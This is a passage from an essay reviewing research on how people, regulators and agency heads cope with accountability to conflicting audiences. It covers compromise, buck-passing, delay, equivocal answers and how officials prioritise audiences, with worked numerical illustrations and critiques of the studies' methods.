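Conflicting audiences also add up to more people than a single audience, and a bigger audience can be harder to face even when its members don't disagree. Bagley (2007), in *Evaluation Apprehension*, describes an experiment by the psychologist Seta and colleagues in which undergraduates expected two faculty members to evaluate them. Adding two fellow students to the panel made the undergraduates more anxious. Adding two high school students instead made them less anxious than the faculty members alone did, as though the less expert judges had diluted the expert ones. The panels differed only in the number and expertise of the evaluators.

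Bagley then ran an experiment with 136 auditors, who normally answer to superiors, clients, investors and regulators. They completed an easy task about audit procedures and a harder one about financial ratios. Those accountable to several parties reported significantly more negative emotion than those accountable to one reviewer or to nobody. They also reported more evaluation apprehension, which is anxiety about being judged. Auditors with one reviewer did not differ significantly from those with none.

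This fits the idea that several audiences are worse than one, but it is weak evidence about disagreement. The parties in Bagley's study could differ in how clear their preferences were and how much pressure they applied, as they do in real audits, and either difference could have caused the distress. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) provide better evidence that disagreement itself matters. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, they found that conflicting demands affected the behaviour of Dutch regulators more than the number of audiences did.

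### Is evasion really the easy option?

Green and colleagues' volunteers also tried to avoid justifying themselves. They relied on decision evasion, which means giving a decision to someone else (buck-passing), delaying it (procrastination) or leaving the situation (exit). Green and colleagues class these as tactics that take little cognitive effort, whereas working out a complex compromise takes a lot.

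But to avoid the conflicting audiences, people were also willing to use escapes that took relatively more time and energy. Evasion is therefore "low-effort" in the sense that it takes little thinking, though it can still take time and energy.

One explanation is that people are still acting as cognitive misers, who save mental effort where they can. Working out a position that satisfies two opposed audiences is harder than agreeing with one, so it makes sense for people to spend more time on duller work to avoid it.

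People whose audiences want opposite things may be trying to avoid confrontation more than mental effort. Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with trade-offs*, writes that readers of the psychological literature could easily conclude that trade-offs are "too cognitively complex, emotionally stressful, and socially awkward" for people to manage well. Only the first of these reasons is about mental effort. A person who found the reasoning easy might still go to some trouble to avoid telling a room of factory workers that some of them should lose their jobs.

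An experimenter could separate these explanations by offering people a way out that is private but mentally demanding. If people would rather spend half an hour alone on difficult puzzles than justify themselves to two audiences, they are probably not trying to avoid thinking. If they accept boring paperwork but refuse the puzzles, saving mental effort is the better explanation.

The same pair of audiences produced both the most complex reasoning and a willingness to pay more to escape. Perhaps some people think harder while others try to leave, or perhaps the same people would prefer to leave but think hard if they have to stay. In the first case, letting people leave could make those who remain look more thoughtful on average without anybody thinking more. In the second, letting people leave would lose some of the careful thought that conflicting audiences would otherwise have produced.

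### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the councillor gains 1 point for pleasing an audience and loses 2 for displeasing one. If she takes either side, she gets 1 − 2 = −1. A compromise mildly satisfies both audiences, which gives her 0.6 in total, minus the effort of working it out. If she leaves the situation, she gains nothing and loses 0.1.

| Option | Compromise takes 0.2, exit costs 0.1 | Compromise takes 0.8, exit costs 0.1 | Compromise takes 0.8, exit costs 0.5 |
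|---|---|---|---|
| Take a side | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Exit | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

She compromises when a compromise is easy to find and leaves when it's hard, because the small loss from leaving is better than the −0.2 she'd get from compromising. If the loss from leaving becomes large enough, she goes back to compromising. In general, compromising is better than leaving whenever the effort it takes is less than 0.6 plus the loss from leaving.

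Taking a side is never the best option here, but only because the penalty for displeasing an audience is so large. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, taking a side would be worth +0.5, more than even the easy compromise. People do take sides in real life. *Public caseworkers' strategies coping with accountability demands* lists entering the controversy and siding with one constituency among people's responses to contradictory demands, along with evasion.

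The biggest omission from these numbers is the discomfort of having to justify oneself at all. People can want to avoid even a single audience. In the 1989 experiment, the accountable volunteers were more nervous than the others, although each had only one partner to meet. Under these numbers, however, someone with a single known audience would always stay, because she could agree with it and get +1.

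Suppose that having to justify herself lowers the councillor's payoff by a further 1.2, whoever is listening, and that she can avoid this only by leaving. With a single known audience, staying is now worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so she will leave if leaving lowers her payoff by 0.1 but not if it lowers it by 0.5. With conflicting audiences and an easy compromise, staying is worth 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so she will leave in either case.

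Green and colleagues found a similar pattern. People used easy escapes from accountability, and accepted more demanding ones to avoid conflicting audiences. The resemblance means we don't need separate explanations for avoiding one audience and avoiding two. But it isn't evidence that discomfort is the cause, because we could have picked any number for the discomfort, and 0.3 would keep the councillor in the room in both cases.

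The discomfort probably also varies a lot between people. Bagley's auditors were not significantly more distressed with one reviewer than with none, perhaps because review is a routine part of their job. Students who rarely have to defend their politics to a stranger may be much more uncomfortable when they do.

The numbers also depend on the compromise working. Both audiences might see it as a betrayal or a sign of weakness. Tetlock told Beck that the public can see preemptive self-criticism as statesmanlike or as flip-flopping, and that George W. Bush successfully labeled John Kerry a flip-flopper in the 2004 presidential election. A politician who expects this treatment should value a compromise at much less than +0.6.

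Another assumption is that both audiences hear the same answer. People who can keep their audiences apart aren't forced to choose between them. The councillor, for example, could agree with the exporters and the workers separately and get +2, at least until one group found out what the other had been told.

### When should compromise win?

Strong arguments on both sides should make a compromise easier to defend, because each audience will hear some of its own best points in it. They may also make it harder to work out, because the councillor can no longer dismiss either side. Green and colleagues found that people facing conflicting audiences reason more complexly when both cases are strong. This doesn't show whether strong arguments would make people choose compromise over leaving. To find out, we'd need to know whether people were more or less eager to escape after reading two strong cases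 than after reading a strong one and a weak one.

A compromise also has to exist. Tetlock told Beck that politicians try to stay within the public's "latitude of acceptance", the range of positions that people will tolerate even if they'd prefer something else. If the exporters' range and the workers' range overlap, the councillor can look for a position inside both. If they don't, the effort is wasted. Tetlock also thought politicians would find it harder to aim for the middle if large parts of the electorate believed different facts. Green and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiment varied the quality of the arguments, not how far apart the audiences were.

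People should be more likely to take a side when one audience has more power over them than the other. Suppose the workers' approval and anger matter only a quarter as much to the councillor as the exporters' do. Siding with the exporters is now worth 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If half of the 0.6 from the easy compromise came from each audience, that compromise is now worth 0.3 + 0.075 − 0.2, or about +0.18. Leaving is still worth −0.1. She should therefore side with the exporters without looking for other options, much as she would if they were her only audience.

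Some evidence for this comes from people who really do answer to several bodies. *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2022) examines which demands civil servants in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands would put first. It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. The threat of a sanction was consistently the most important. The audience's expertise and the civil servants' relationship with it also mattered, but their influence depended much more on the context.

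Officials don't always side with whoever has the most formal authority, though. In *Accountability intensity and bureaucrats' response to conflicting expectations*, Tu and Gong (2022) report a survey experiment with local bureaucrats in China whose superiors and citizens wanted different things. The bureaucrats tended to put more effort into tasks that served citizens' interests. But Tu and Gong conclude that overly strict accountability may crowd out this motivation and push officials to follow their superiors' orders mechanically. A powerful audience may therefore have to use its power, or threaten to, before people put it first.

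Bagley describes two studies in which auditors knew what both a client and a partner in their own firm wanted. When the client cared more about keeping fees low than about audit quality, managers relied more on the work of the client's internal auditors. Client pressure on fees also changed how auditors planned their time and procedures. The partner's preferences had no significant effect in either study, even though the partner was senior to the people making the decisions. One possible reason is that a client can take its business elsewhere, so it may be able to do more damage than the partner.

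These studies support the prediction that one audience can outweigh another, but they provide less evidence about compromise and evasion. Knowing which of two demands people put first doesn't tell us whether they would rather have compromised or handed the problem to a colleague.

People may also discount an audience because they think it has no right to judge them. Lerner and Tetlock, in a review that Beck quotes, warn that people who sense that an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. The councillor might treat the exporters as legitimate and the workers as outside agitators, which effectively leaves her with one audience. If she thinks neither group has a right to judge her, she may defend her own position more strongly or disengage, and a fair-minded compromise becomes the least likely result.

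People who have already taken a stand should also find compromise less attractive. If the councillor campaigned for free trade last year, the workers are already angry and the exporters will notice any retreat. The 1989 results suggest she would look for reasons she had been right all along. Tetlock gives Lyndon Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War as a famous example of a leader defending a position more stubbornly, but adds that administrations sometimes retreat tactically to limit their losses. It's unclear whether critics in a second audience would harden her position or give her an excuse to change it. The 1989 experiment varied commitment with only one audience at a time, and the free trade experiment varied audiences and arguments, so we can't tell from either one.

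The condition Green and colleagues tested most directly was how much effort escape takes. They looked at how much time and energy people would spend to avoid their audiences. The illustration also predicts that people will go back to compromising once escape takes too much effort, but this doesn't follow from the findings. People who can't leave might compromise, or they might side with whichever audience seems less frightening.

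People can also lose much more by some forms of evasion than by others. Someone who leaves a job to avoid a decision gives up a lot, whereas someone who puts the decision off until next month may lose almost nothing and keep both audiences hopeful. Delay was one of the options in the drug-approval experiment discussed in the next section. But people who delay aren't always avoiding thought. Tetlock told Beck that accountability to too many audiences can produce "analysis paralysis", where people keep examining a problem without settling it. A councillor who postpones a vote to commission another study might be working on a compromise or hoping the issue will go away, and her audiences would have trouble telling which.

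## How do people avoid a decision they would have to defend?

Buck-passing can be as hard to recognise as stalling, because it looks much like referring a question to an expert. So we can't measure evasion just by counting postponed or delegated decisions. An experimenter has to change something that should matter mainly to people avoiding blame, such as whether anyone will find out who decided, and see whether people behave differently.

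In their 1977 book on the conflict theory of decision making, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann grouped several of these behaviours together as defensive avoidance, which includes buck-passing, procrastination and bolstering. R2 Resilience's *Decision Making* (2022) summarises their five ways of coping with a stressful decision, of which defensive avoidance is one. People may also ignore the risks and carry on as before, adopt whatever others most recommend, panic and take any option that promises quick relief, or search carefully and weigh the options. Janis and Mann called this last pattern vigilance and generally thought it best.

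In Janis and Mann's theory, people become vigilant if every option looks risky but they still have time and some hope of finding a better one. If they lose that hope, they turn to defensive avoidance. Janis and Mann included bolstering in this category, even though someone who bolsters does choose something, because talking up one's choice is another way to stop worrying about the risks. In Tetlock's model, by contrast, people bolster after taking a stand and use evasion to avoid taking one.

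### A drug that would save more people than it killed

A new drug with dangerous side effects creates the kind of decision Janis and Mann had in mind, because people may die whether or not it goes on sale. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge whether such a drug was acceptable for the US market. They varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants were accountable for their judgements.

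People were more accepting of drugs with greater benefits and smaller risks. They tolerated risk least when they were accountable and the drug was not already on sale. If an unapproved drug posed a moderate or high risk, accountable people were especially likely to procrastinate, to pass the decision to someone else and to think in integratively complex ways, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed.

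Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion and blame avoidance, which reinforce each other. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People measure losses from the status quo, so they count deaths from a new drug's side effects as losses and the lives it saves only as gains. Blame avoidance matters because the families of people killed by side effects know whom to blame, whereas a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug looks like a victim of the disease.

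Saying that loss aversion and fear of blame "reinforce each other" is a stronger claim than saying that both are present. In a made-up example, a drug would save 100 lives a year and cause 20 deaths. Someone who counts each death twice because of loss aversion would still approve it (100 − 40 = 60), and so would someone with no loss aversion who counts each death three times for fear of blame (100 − 60 = 40). If the same person has both tendencies and they multiply, each death counts six times and the person would reject the drug (100 − 120 = −20). If the extra weights only added up, each death would count four times and the person would still approve it (100 − 80 = 20).

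If the drug is already on sale and the question is whether to withdraw it, the same two tendencies lead people to favour keeping it, because withdrawal would cause 100 deaths and prevent 20.

Another explanation is that the volunteers may not have believed the numbers they were given. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) point out in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that we often learn about a drug's risks only after it is on the market. Accountable people may have been more careful about dangers that nobody had discovered yet. An experimenter could check by telling some volunteers that doctors abroad had prescribed the unapproved drug safely for twenty years. If accountable people were still just as reluctant to approve it, worry about undiscovered side effects would be a poor explanation.

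### Thinking hard and still not deciding

It's surprising that complex thought and evasion increased together, because conflict theory treats vigilance and defensive avoidance as alternatives. A University of Calgary guide to career decisions describes defensive avoiders as people who deny there is a problem and won't seriously discuss making a decision. The accountable people in the drug experiment don't sound like this, since someone in denial has no reason to write about several sides of the problem.

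Thinking may have made the decision harder. A volunteer who works out who would die under each option may well feel less able to choose. In *Delegating Decisions*, the marketing researchers Steffel and Williams (2017) note that Tetlock and Boettger also found that the more difficult people thought the choice was, the more likely they were to invite somebody else to review and perhaps revise it. This is only a correlation, and a conscientious person might also want a review before releasing a drug that kills people. Some of what the experiment counted as buck-passing may therefore have been justified referral.

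Research on consumers also suggests that people who avoid a choice aren't necessarily saving effort. In *Choosing to avoid*, Luce (1998) studied purchases that involved upsetting trade-offs. More negative emotion led people to choose avoidant options more often, and choosing one left them feeling less bad afterwards. Longer response times statistically accounted for part of the link between emotion and avoidance, whereas we'd expect people trying to think less to respond faster. The extra time could have been dithering, though, so these results don't show that avoiders reasoned well.

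*The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) reviewed research on several kinds of decision avoidance and emphasized the difficulty of selecting an option and the regret people expect to feel. A hard choice could easily lead to both complex thought and evasion, even if neither causes the other. It's also possible that, as with the volunteers who faced conflicting audiences, some volunteers reasoned more complexly while others passed the decision on.

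If thinking about a decision makes people evade it, a hospital that asks its doctors for more thorough justifications may get fewer decisions as well as better reasoning. If the difficulty of the case causes both the thinking and the evasion, asking for justifications won't by itself reduce the number of decisions. To find out, an experimenter could have everyone decide about the same drug and answer to the same audience, ask only half of them to write out the arguments on both sides, and count how many in each group put off the decision.

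A high complexity score doesn't mean that someone is close to deciding. A person who has found good reasons on both sides also has a respectable explanation for not having decided yet.

### Delay

While a person delays, critics have no decision to attack, and something may happen that makes the choice easier. The delay often harms other people. Each year without the made-up drug leads to 80 more deaths on balance, although waiting could still be right. If another year of trials had a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would kill 1,000 people, waiting would prevent 100 deaths on average, more than the 80 it would cause. With a 5 per cent chance, it would prevent only 50 on average, too few to justify the delay.

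A delay to gather information is useful only if the information could change the decision. An experimenter could offer some people a delay during which new trial results will arrive, and others a delay with no new information. Someone who wants to decide well has much less use for the second kind. If accountable people want it nearly as much as the first, they are probably stalling.

Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability made people delay more in the risky cases. Their comparison alone can't establish that these people delayed too much, because those who answered to nobody may have been too hasty.

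### Leaving things as they are

People can also promptly decide to change nothing. This appeals to them even without an audience. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four scenarios from the 1988 experiments in which Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated the bias. Everyone chose among the same options, but some people read that one option was the current arrangement. In two experiments with 311 and 316 participants, that label made an option clearly more popular for dividing a budget, investing money and choosing a college job, but not for choosing a car's colour.

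These scenarios didn't require people to justify their choice to anyone, so avoiding blame can't be the whole explanation. People can also have sensible reasons for preferring the status quo, such as the effort or expense of switching or uncertainty about the alternatives. To test whether people choose inaction to avoid blame, an experimenter has to vary how much blame they could face.

In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) used a game in which one player could take money from another, either by acting or by failing to act. In some versions, a third player could punish the taker by reducing their payment. Takers more often took the money by inaction when they could be punished. The possibility of punishment gave them no better reason to think inaction was morally right, so the change is good evidence that some of them chose it strategically.

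The Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them* gives the example of a cashier who hands a customer an extra $20 by mistake. The customer may be similarly tempted to say nothing, because keeping quiet looks much less like theft than taking $20 from the till, even though it costs the shop the same amount.

Doing nothing doesn't always preserve the status quo, though. Approving a new drug is both an action and a change, so Tetlock and Boettger's accountable volunteers could have been wary of either. An experiment could separate the two fears by using a drug whose approval lapses every year unless an official renews it. An official who fears blame for acting would be tempted to let it lapse, while one who fears blame for changing things would renew it.

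Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries far too much about approving a harmful drug compared with keeping a useful one from patients. They think the agency's desire to avoid blame makes this imbalance worse, which would mean that some patients go without useful drugs partly to protect the agency from criticism.

### Handing the choice to someone else

Buck-passing has an advantage over delay because the decision gets made. In *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs* (The Irish Times, 2016), Steffel and Williams summarise seven experiments on buck-passing that they ran with Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham. Participants had to choose meals, hotels, investments or tasks, and were two to three times as likely to delegate when the choice affected somebody else and the options were unappealing.

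Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one experiment in which people imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip. They could choose the hotel themselves or leave the choice to an office manager. People delegated more when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were poor two-star hotels rather than luxurious five-star ones. An office manager may know the boss's tastes better, but that should be a good reason to delegate the choice of a five-star hotel too.

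A further experiment offered only unappealing hotels and varied whether the boss would know who had chosen. People delegated more if the boss would know, so they were partly avoiding blame. But even when the boss would not know, they delegated more than when they were booking for themselves. Steffel argues that people also dislike feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome. They may also have delegated because it's harder to guess what someone else would like.

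People delegated the choice only to somebody of equal or higher status who would be officially responsible for the result, and the other person's expertise didn't matter. This is the strongest evidence against justified referral, because people who wanted a better decision should have cared a lot about expertise and much less about official responsibility.

This also makes it unlikely that the participants simply wanted the matter settled. Otto, Clarkson and Kardes (2014), in *Why We Decide Not To Decide*, propose that people avoid decisions to reach cognitive closure, roughly the relief of no longer having an open question. Handing the decision to a junior colleague or tossing a coin could provide that relief. But participants' greater reluctance to choose for others didn't make them more willing to flip a coin or to delay.

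The result for delay seems to contradict the drug experiment, in which accountable people procrastinated more. This may be because delay has different consequences in the two cases. Someone who puts off booking the boss's hotel will still have to book it and get the blame if it's bad. Delaying a drug's approval keeps it away from patients in the meantime, and few people will trace a death to the delay.

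People also delegate choices that affect only themselves. In a pilot study for their 2017 paper, Steffel and Williams asked 196 people to imagine having a choice between two ice cream flavours they liked about equally, and then disliking the one they got. On a seven-point scale, people expected to feel 5.91 responsible if they had chosen the flavour themselves and 4.52 if they had let the server choose. Their rating of the server's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27 when the server chose, but was still lower than their own. The two ratings add up to nearly the same total in both cases (7.60 and 7.79), so people seem to think delegation moves responsibility from one person to another.

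In the eight main experiments, people delegated difficult decisions whether or not the decision was important and whether or not the other person was an expert. Steffel and Williams attribute this to anticipated regret, the worry that a bad result will be one's own fault. Someone choosing ice cream for herself answers to nobody, so people don't have to be accountable to others to pass the buck, though accountability gives them another reason to do it.

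Delegating a decision also reduces the blame that audiences assign. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports experiments in which people read about a legislature delegating to an agency and rated how much blame each deserved. They blamed the legislature significantly less even when the agency was powerless to change the outcome. A powerless agency can't contribute any expertise, so the only benefit of delegating was to make the legislature look less guilty. The public is worse off because it ends up blaming an agency that decided nothing.

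### Paying to leave

People will even pay to get out of having to disappoint someone. *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) used the dictator game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to share with another. Players could also leave with $9, in which case the other person got nothing and never learned there was money to share. About a third of the players left.

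People who left the game got $9, and the other player got nothing. If they had cared only about money, they would have stayed and kept all $10, and if they had wanted to be generous, they could have kept $9 and given the other player the remaining dollar. They apparently gave up the dollar to keep the other player from finding out about the game, because almost nobody left a version in which the other player would never have known about it anyway.

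Someone who withdraws from a decision on principle should do so even in private, which helps distinguish principled withdrawal from evasion. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should leave a case about it whether or not anyone knows about the shares, because the conflict of interest exists either way. Most players in Dana and colleagues' game did not leave in private, but they also never had to explain themselves to the other player, so the game is only a rough stand-in for accountability.

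### Answering without answering

People who can't delay, delegate or leave may still be able to answer vaguely. Janet Bavelas and colleagues at the University of Victoria called this "disqualification" and traced it to situations where every direct answer is unattractive. In one of their examples, a debate moderator asked Walter Mondale, a candidate for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination, whether he favoured federal gun control. Mondale condemned one kind of cheap handgun, which avoided offending either side in the wider argument.

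*A Situational Explanation of Discourse* (Bavelas, Black and colleagues, 1986) describes an experiment in which students imagined being a member of parliament. A reporter from their home district asked which of two routes they preferred for a new highway. Some students read that both routes had advantages and disadvantages and that voters were evenly divided. They sent vague replies that didn't answer the question. Others read that one route was clearly better and that voters favoured it, and they gave clear, direct answers. All the students replied in writing and had time to choose their words, so time pressure didn't cause the vagueness.

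But the students with divided voters also had a harder question to answer, and they may not have known which route was better. Green and colleagues' free trade experiment avoided this problem by varying the arguments separately from the audiences, and the highway experiment would be more convincing with the same design. If one route were clearly better and voters were still divided, it would be much harder to explain a vague answer as genuine uncertainty.

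Bavelas and colleagues then tested their theory on real politicians. At the Liberal Party of Canada's leadership convention in 1984, an interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could happily say yes. Supporters of his main rival, Jean Chrétien, would be disloyal to the party if they said no and would help Turner if they said yes.

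The interviewer spoke to 38 delegates, but the team analysed only 12 answers, six from each camp. They dropped some answers because of mistakes in the interviews or because the delegate had not been elected, and matched the rest by sex and first language. Judges then scored each answer on four dimensions, giving higher scores to more equivocal answers.

| What the judges scored | Turner supporters | Chrétien supporters |
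|---|---|---|
| Whether the speaker gave a personal opinion | −0.44 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whether the speaker addressed the interviewer | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Whether the answer was direct | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Total | −0.98 | 0.98 |

Chrétien's supporters' answers were significantly more equivocal overall, and they took longer to start speaking (1.80 seconds against 0.75). Their answers were no less clear, but they avoided the question, mostly by withholding their own opinion or talking about a related topic, such as how well the party would do under Chrétien.

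Bavelas and colleagues defend the tiny sample by saying it makes the test more conservative. A small sample does make a real difference harder to detect, but a significant result from 12 people is also more likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration than one from several hundred. Since nobody assigned the delegates to candidates at random, Chrétien's supporters may also have sincerely doubted that Turner could win. Also asking all the delegates for an anonymous prediction would have helped to separate this doubt from tact.

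The wider evidence is more reassuring. Bavelas and colleagues report the same basic effect in 19 earlier experiments, in which people answered in writing, by telephone or face to face. Tanaka and Bell (1996) gave hypothetical scenarios to students in the United States and Japan, and the results strongly supported the theory.

A vague answer spares both audiences the answer they'd most dislike, but the vagueness may annoy them. Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012) describes two experiments in which Susan Kline's team studied how audiences judge messages from companies. People thought equivocal messages were appropriate when every direct answer was bad, and preferred direct ones otherwise. So listeners may not mind vagueness much if they can see the speaker's difficulty. Reporters often can see it and press anyway. During the 1984 vice-presidential debate, an interviewer asked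 George H. W. Bush whether he agreed with President Reagan that abortion was akin to murder, and repeated the question after a long, evasive reply. Bush stumbled, then said that he supported the president's position.

Bavelas and colleagues conclude that such answers reveal a politician's situation rather than character. Their own data suggest that this goes too far. All six of Chrétien's supporters faced the same dilemma, yet two answered yes in a few words, and another said no and explained at length why Turner would lose Alberta.

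## Do officials and managers respond as laboratory volunteers do?

Tetlock's volunteers expected one awkward conversation with a stranger they would probably never see again. A regulator may have to face the same minister, journalists and companies for years. Regulators also know their field and regularly make hard decisions, so they might cope better than students, or they might know more ways to avoid making those decisions.

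Aleksovska and Schillemans tested this most directly, with 270 Dutch regulators. They used a vignette, a short, realistic description of a situation at work, and varied how many audiences the regulators had to answer to and whether the demands on them conflicted. Multiple audiences and conflicting demands often go together, but a single ministry can make conflicting demands, such as stricter and cheaper inspections, and two audiences, such as a ministry and a court, can want the same thing.

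Both factors affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflict had the larger effect. Procrastination was also one of the evasions in the drug-approval experiment, so this part of the laboratory research seems relevant to professional decision-makers.

Seeking help is harder to interpret, because a regulator who phones a colleague may want to understand the case better or to share the blame if the decision goes wrong. Steffel and Williams's hotel experiments suggest that researchers could find out which by letting regulators choose between an expert who takes no responsibility and a superior who signs the decision. Delay is also easier in a vignette, because no real company is waiting for an answer.

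Officials may also be unsure what would satisfy an audience, roughly like a volunteer who does not know a partner's views. Accountable Governance's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* summarises a study by Aleksovska that compared accountability for following specific rules with accountability for meeting looser standards. If the laboratory findings carry over, looser standards should make people think harder. An online vignette and a classroom experiment did not clearly support Aleksovska's predictions, but they gave tentative signs that people put in more effort under looser standards.

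### How often do audiences disagree?

In *Conflictual Accountability* (2021), Schillemans, Overman and colleagues surveyed the heads of government agencies in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These agencies do public work, such as paying benefits or regulating financial markets, with some independence from ministers. Of the 1,096 agency heads invited, 496 completed the survey. Each picked the agency's most important task, rated how relevant 18 possible audiences were to that task, and said whether the relevant ones held mostly similar or mostly different views.

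Nearly all of the agency heads answered to many audiences. They considered their parent ministry the most important, but most of the others mattered too. Only about half thought that their audiences disagreed, and most of the rest thought that they agreed. So researchers who assume that many audiences must be conflicting audiences are wrong about roughly half of these agencies, at least as their heads see it. Some of the audiences may agree because a skilled agency head persuaded them to.

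Agency heads who saw conflict differed from the rest in four ways:

| What was higher where heads saw conflict | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the people the ministry sent to meetings | 15.99 | < .001 | 3.8% |
| Importance the head gave to understanding all sides | 10.26 | .001 | 2.5% |
| Frequency of meetings with outside stakeholders | 4.51 | .034 | 1.1% |
| Frequency of the ministry's requests for information | 4.48 | .035 | 1.1% |

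The last column is partial eta squared, calculated from the F values. It is the share of the variation associated with seeing conflict, after removing what the control variables explain. For the outcomes combined, Schillemans and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .043, or about 4 per cent. Their other figures for the same test imply .061, so there may be an error, but the relationship is modest either way. They call the patterns "strong", which seems too generous. Knowing that an agency head sees conflict would help only a little in predicting how often that person meets stakeholders.

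Schillemans and colleagues interpret the second row, which looks like the most direct parallel with the laboratory, as greater integrative complexity. But the agency heads rated their own approach, and nobody scored anything they had written. Someone who has just said that the agency's audiences disagree is quite likely to say it's important to understand different sides. Scoring the memos in which agency heads justified real decisions would be a much better test.

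The survey can't show whether conflict caused any of these differences. An agency head who meets more companies and patient groups will hear about more disagreements, so the meetings could have come first. Schillemans and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, though they find it unconvincing. They think political importance is a more likely explanation. When an agency's work is in the news, ministers pay attention, campaigners ask for meetings and people argue about what the agency should do, all at the same time. Regulatory agencies and larger agencies reported more conflict, which fits this explanation. The main test adjusted for country, type of agency and task, but size wasn't among the listed controls.

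We also don't know much about the agency heads who didn't take part. The response rate ranged from 28 per cent in the United Kingdom to 60 per cent in Denmark. In the three countries where the team checked, those who didn't respond were similar to those who did in gender and in the size of their agencies. But agency heads in the middle of a public fight may have been less likely to respond because they were too busy.

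If the survey's patterns do reflect responses to conflict, officials also try to change their situation, which the volunteers couldn't do. In the experiments, the audience's views were fixed, and the volunteers could only decide how to respond to them. Schillemans and colleagues think that ministers send senior people to tighten their control over a contested agency, while agency heads meet outside groups to build support. An agency with several masters may gain freedom, because none of them can control it alone. Tetlock told Beck that outside the laboratory, each side also tries to influence the audiences to which the other must answer.

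### Whose demand comes first?

Officials can also rank their audiences and deal with the most important one first. The laboratory studies mostly left this out because a volunteer preparing for one conversation has little to rank.

Aleksovska and colleagues used an experiment with British and Dutch civil servants to test two views of accountability against each other. In the classical view, accountability is about hierarchy and control, so officials would be expected to put first whoever can punish them. In the newer view, it is about managing expectations, so they would also care about an audience's expertise and their relationship with it. The main result, that sanctions mattered most, favours the classical view. In another study, summarised in Accountable Governance, agency heads likewise felt more accountable to central government if they reported to it often and thought it likely to reward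 or sanction their policies.

However, the ranking can depend on the subject of the complaint. Rimkutė and van der Voet (2023), in *When do bureaucrats respond to external demands?*, also ran a conjoint experiment. They showed 132 staff of European Union agencies eight pairs of complaints and asked which one in each pair the agency should answer first. The complaints varied in who made them, what kind of conduct they concerned and whether they had attracted bad press.

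Overall, participants gave priority to complaints from the European Commission and the European Parliament. The odds of choosing a complaint (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were about twice as high if it came from a Commissioner as if it came from the general public, and about 1.6 times as high if it came from a member of the Parliament. Bad press also roughly doubled the odds.

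For complaints about ethics, this order reversed. Complaints from members of the Parliament had about a ninth of the odds of getting priority that the public's had, and Commissioners' complaints had about a third. Bad press also had its largest effect on ethical complaints, multiplying their odds of priority by about eight. It multiplied the odds for technical complaints by about three and had no reliable effect on complaints about legal procedure. Ethical complaints went from the lowest priority of all to the highest when there was bad press.

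Rimkutė and van der Voet then interviewed 16 participants. Some said that the public has a better claim to judge moral questions, and one thought that a Commissioner who doubts an agency's performance must have hard proof. Another said that press coverage affects "the urgency, not the importance" of a request. The researchers conclude that officials are protecting their agency's reputation and so put first whoever could damage it most on the subject in question. This is plausible, but an official who thinks the Commissioner is probably right would make the same choice as one who is afraid of the Commissioner. It is also hard to tell these motives apart from the interviews, because people are more comfortable admitting to respect for evidence than to fear.

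Only 9.6 per cent of the people invited took part, so these rankings may not be typical of EU agencies. They are also, more basically, limited as evidence about conflicting audiences, because the complaints in each pair competed for attention but were not incompatible. An agency could answer both the Commissioner and the public, one after the other.

Ranking the audiences solves a shortage of time, but it doesn't help if the Commissioner wants the agency to approve a pesticide and the public wants a ban. The agency then has to side with one of them, find a compromise or avoid deciding, and ranking them means choosing which one to conform to.

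### Justifying oneself to colleagues

Managers also have an audience in their own department, which has its own idea of what makes a good argument. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied this in a simulated meeting with professional staff from several advertising agencies. The staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions, and the research was more informative for some than for others.

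Accountability made the departments differ more in how much weight they gave the research. Account managers and researchers, whose supervisors tend to favour numbers and analysis, gave it more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose colleagues tend to value empathy and personal judgement, gave it less.

In a made-up example, everybody privately gives an advertisement 8 out of 10, and the research suggests 4. When neither is accountable, a researcher who puts 60 per cent of the weight on the data and the rest on her own impression predicts 5.6, and a creative who puts 30 per cent on the data predicts 6.8. If accountability shifts each person's weighting ten percentage points toward their department's preference, the researcher predicts 5.2 and the creative 7.2. The gap grows from 1.2 points to 2, although both people have the same data and the same first impression.

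People conformed to the boss's view of how to judge advertisements, without needing to know which ones the boss liked. This supports Patil and colleagues' worry that people can meet a demand for good process just by conforming. Brown calls this kind of conformity "policy bolstering" and warns that asking people from different departments to justify themselves may make it harder for them to agree.

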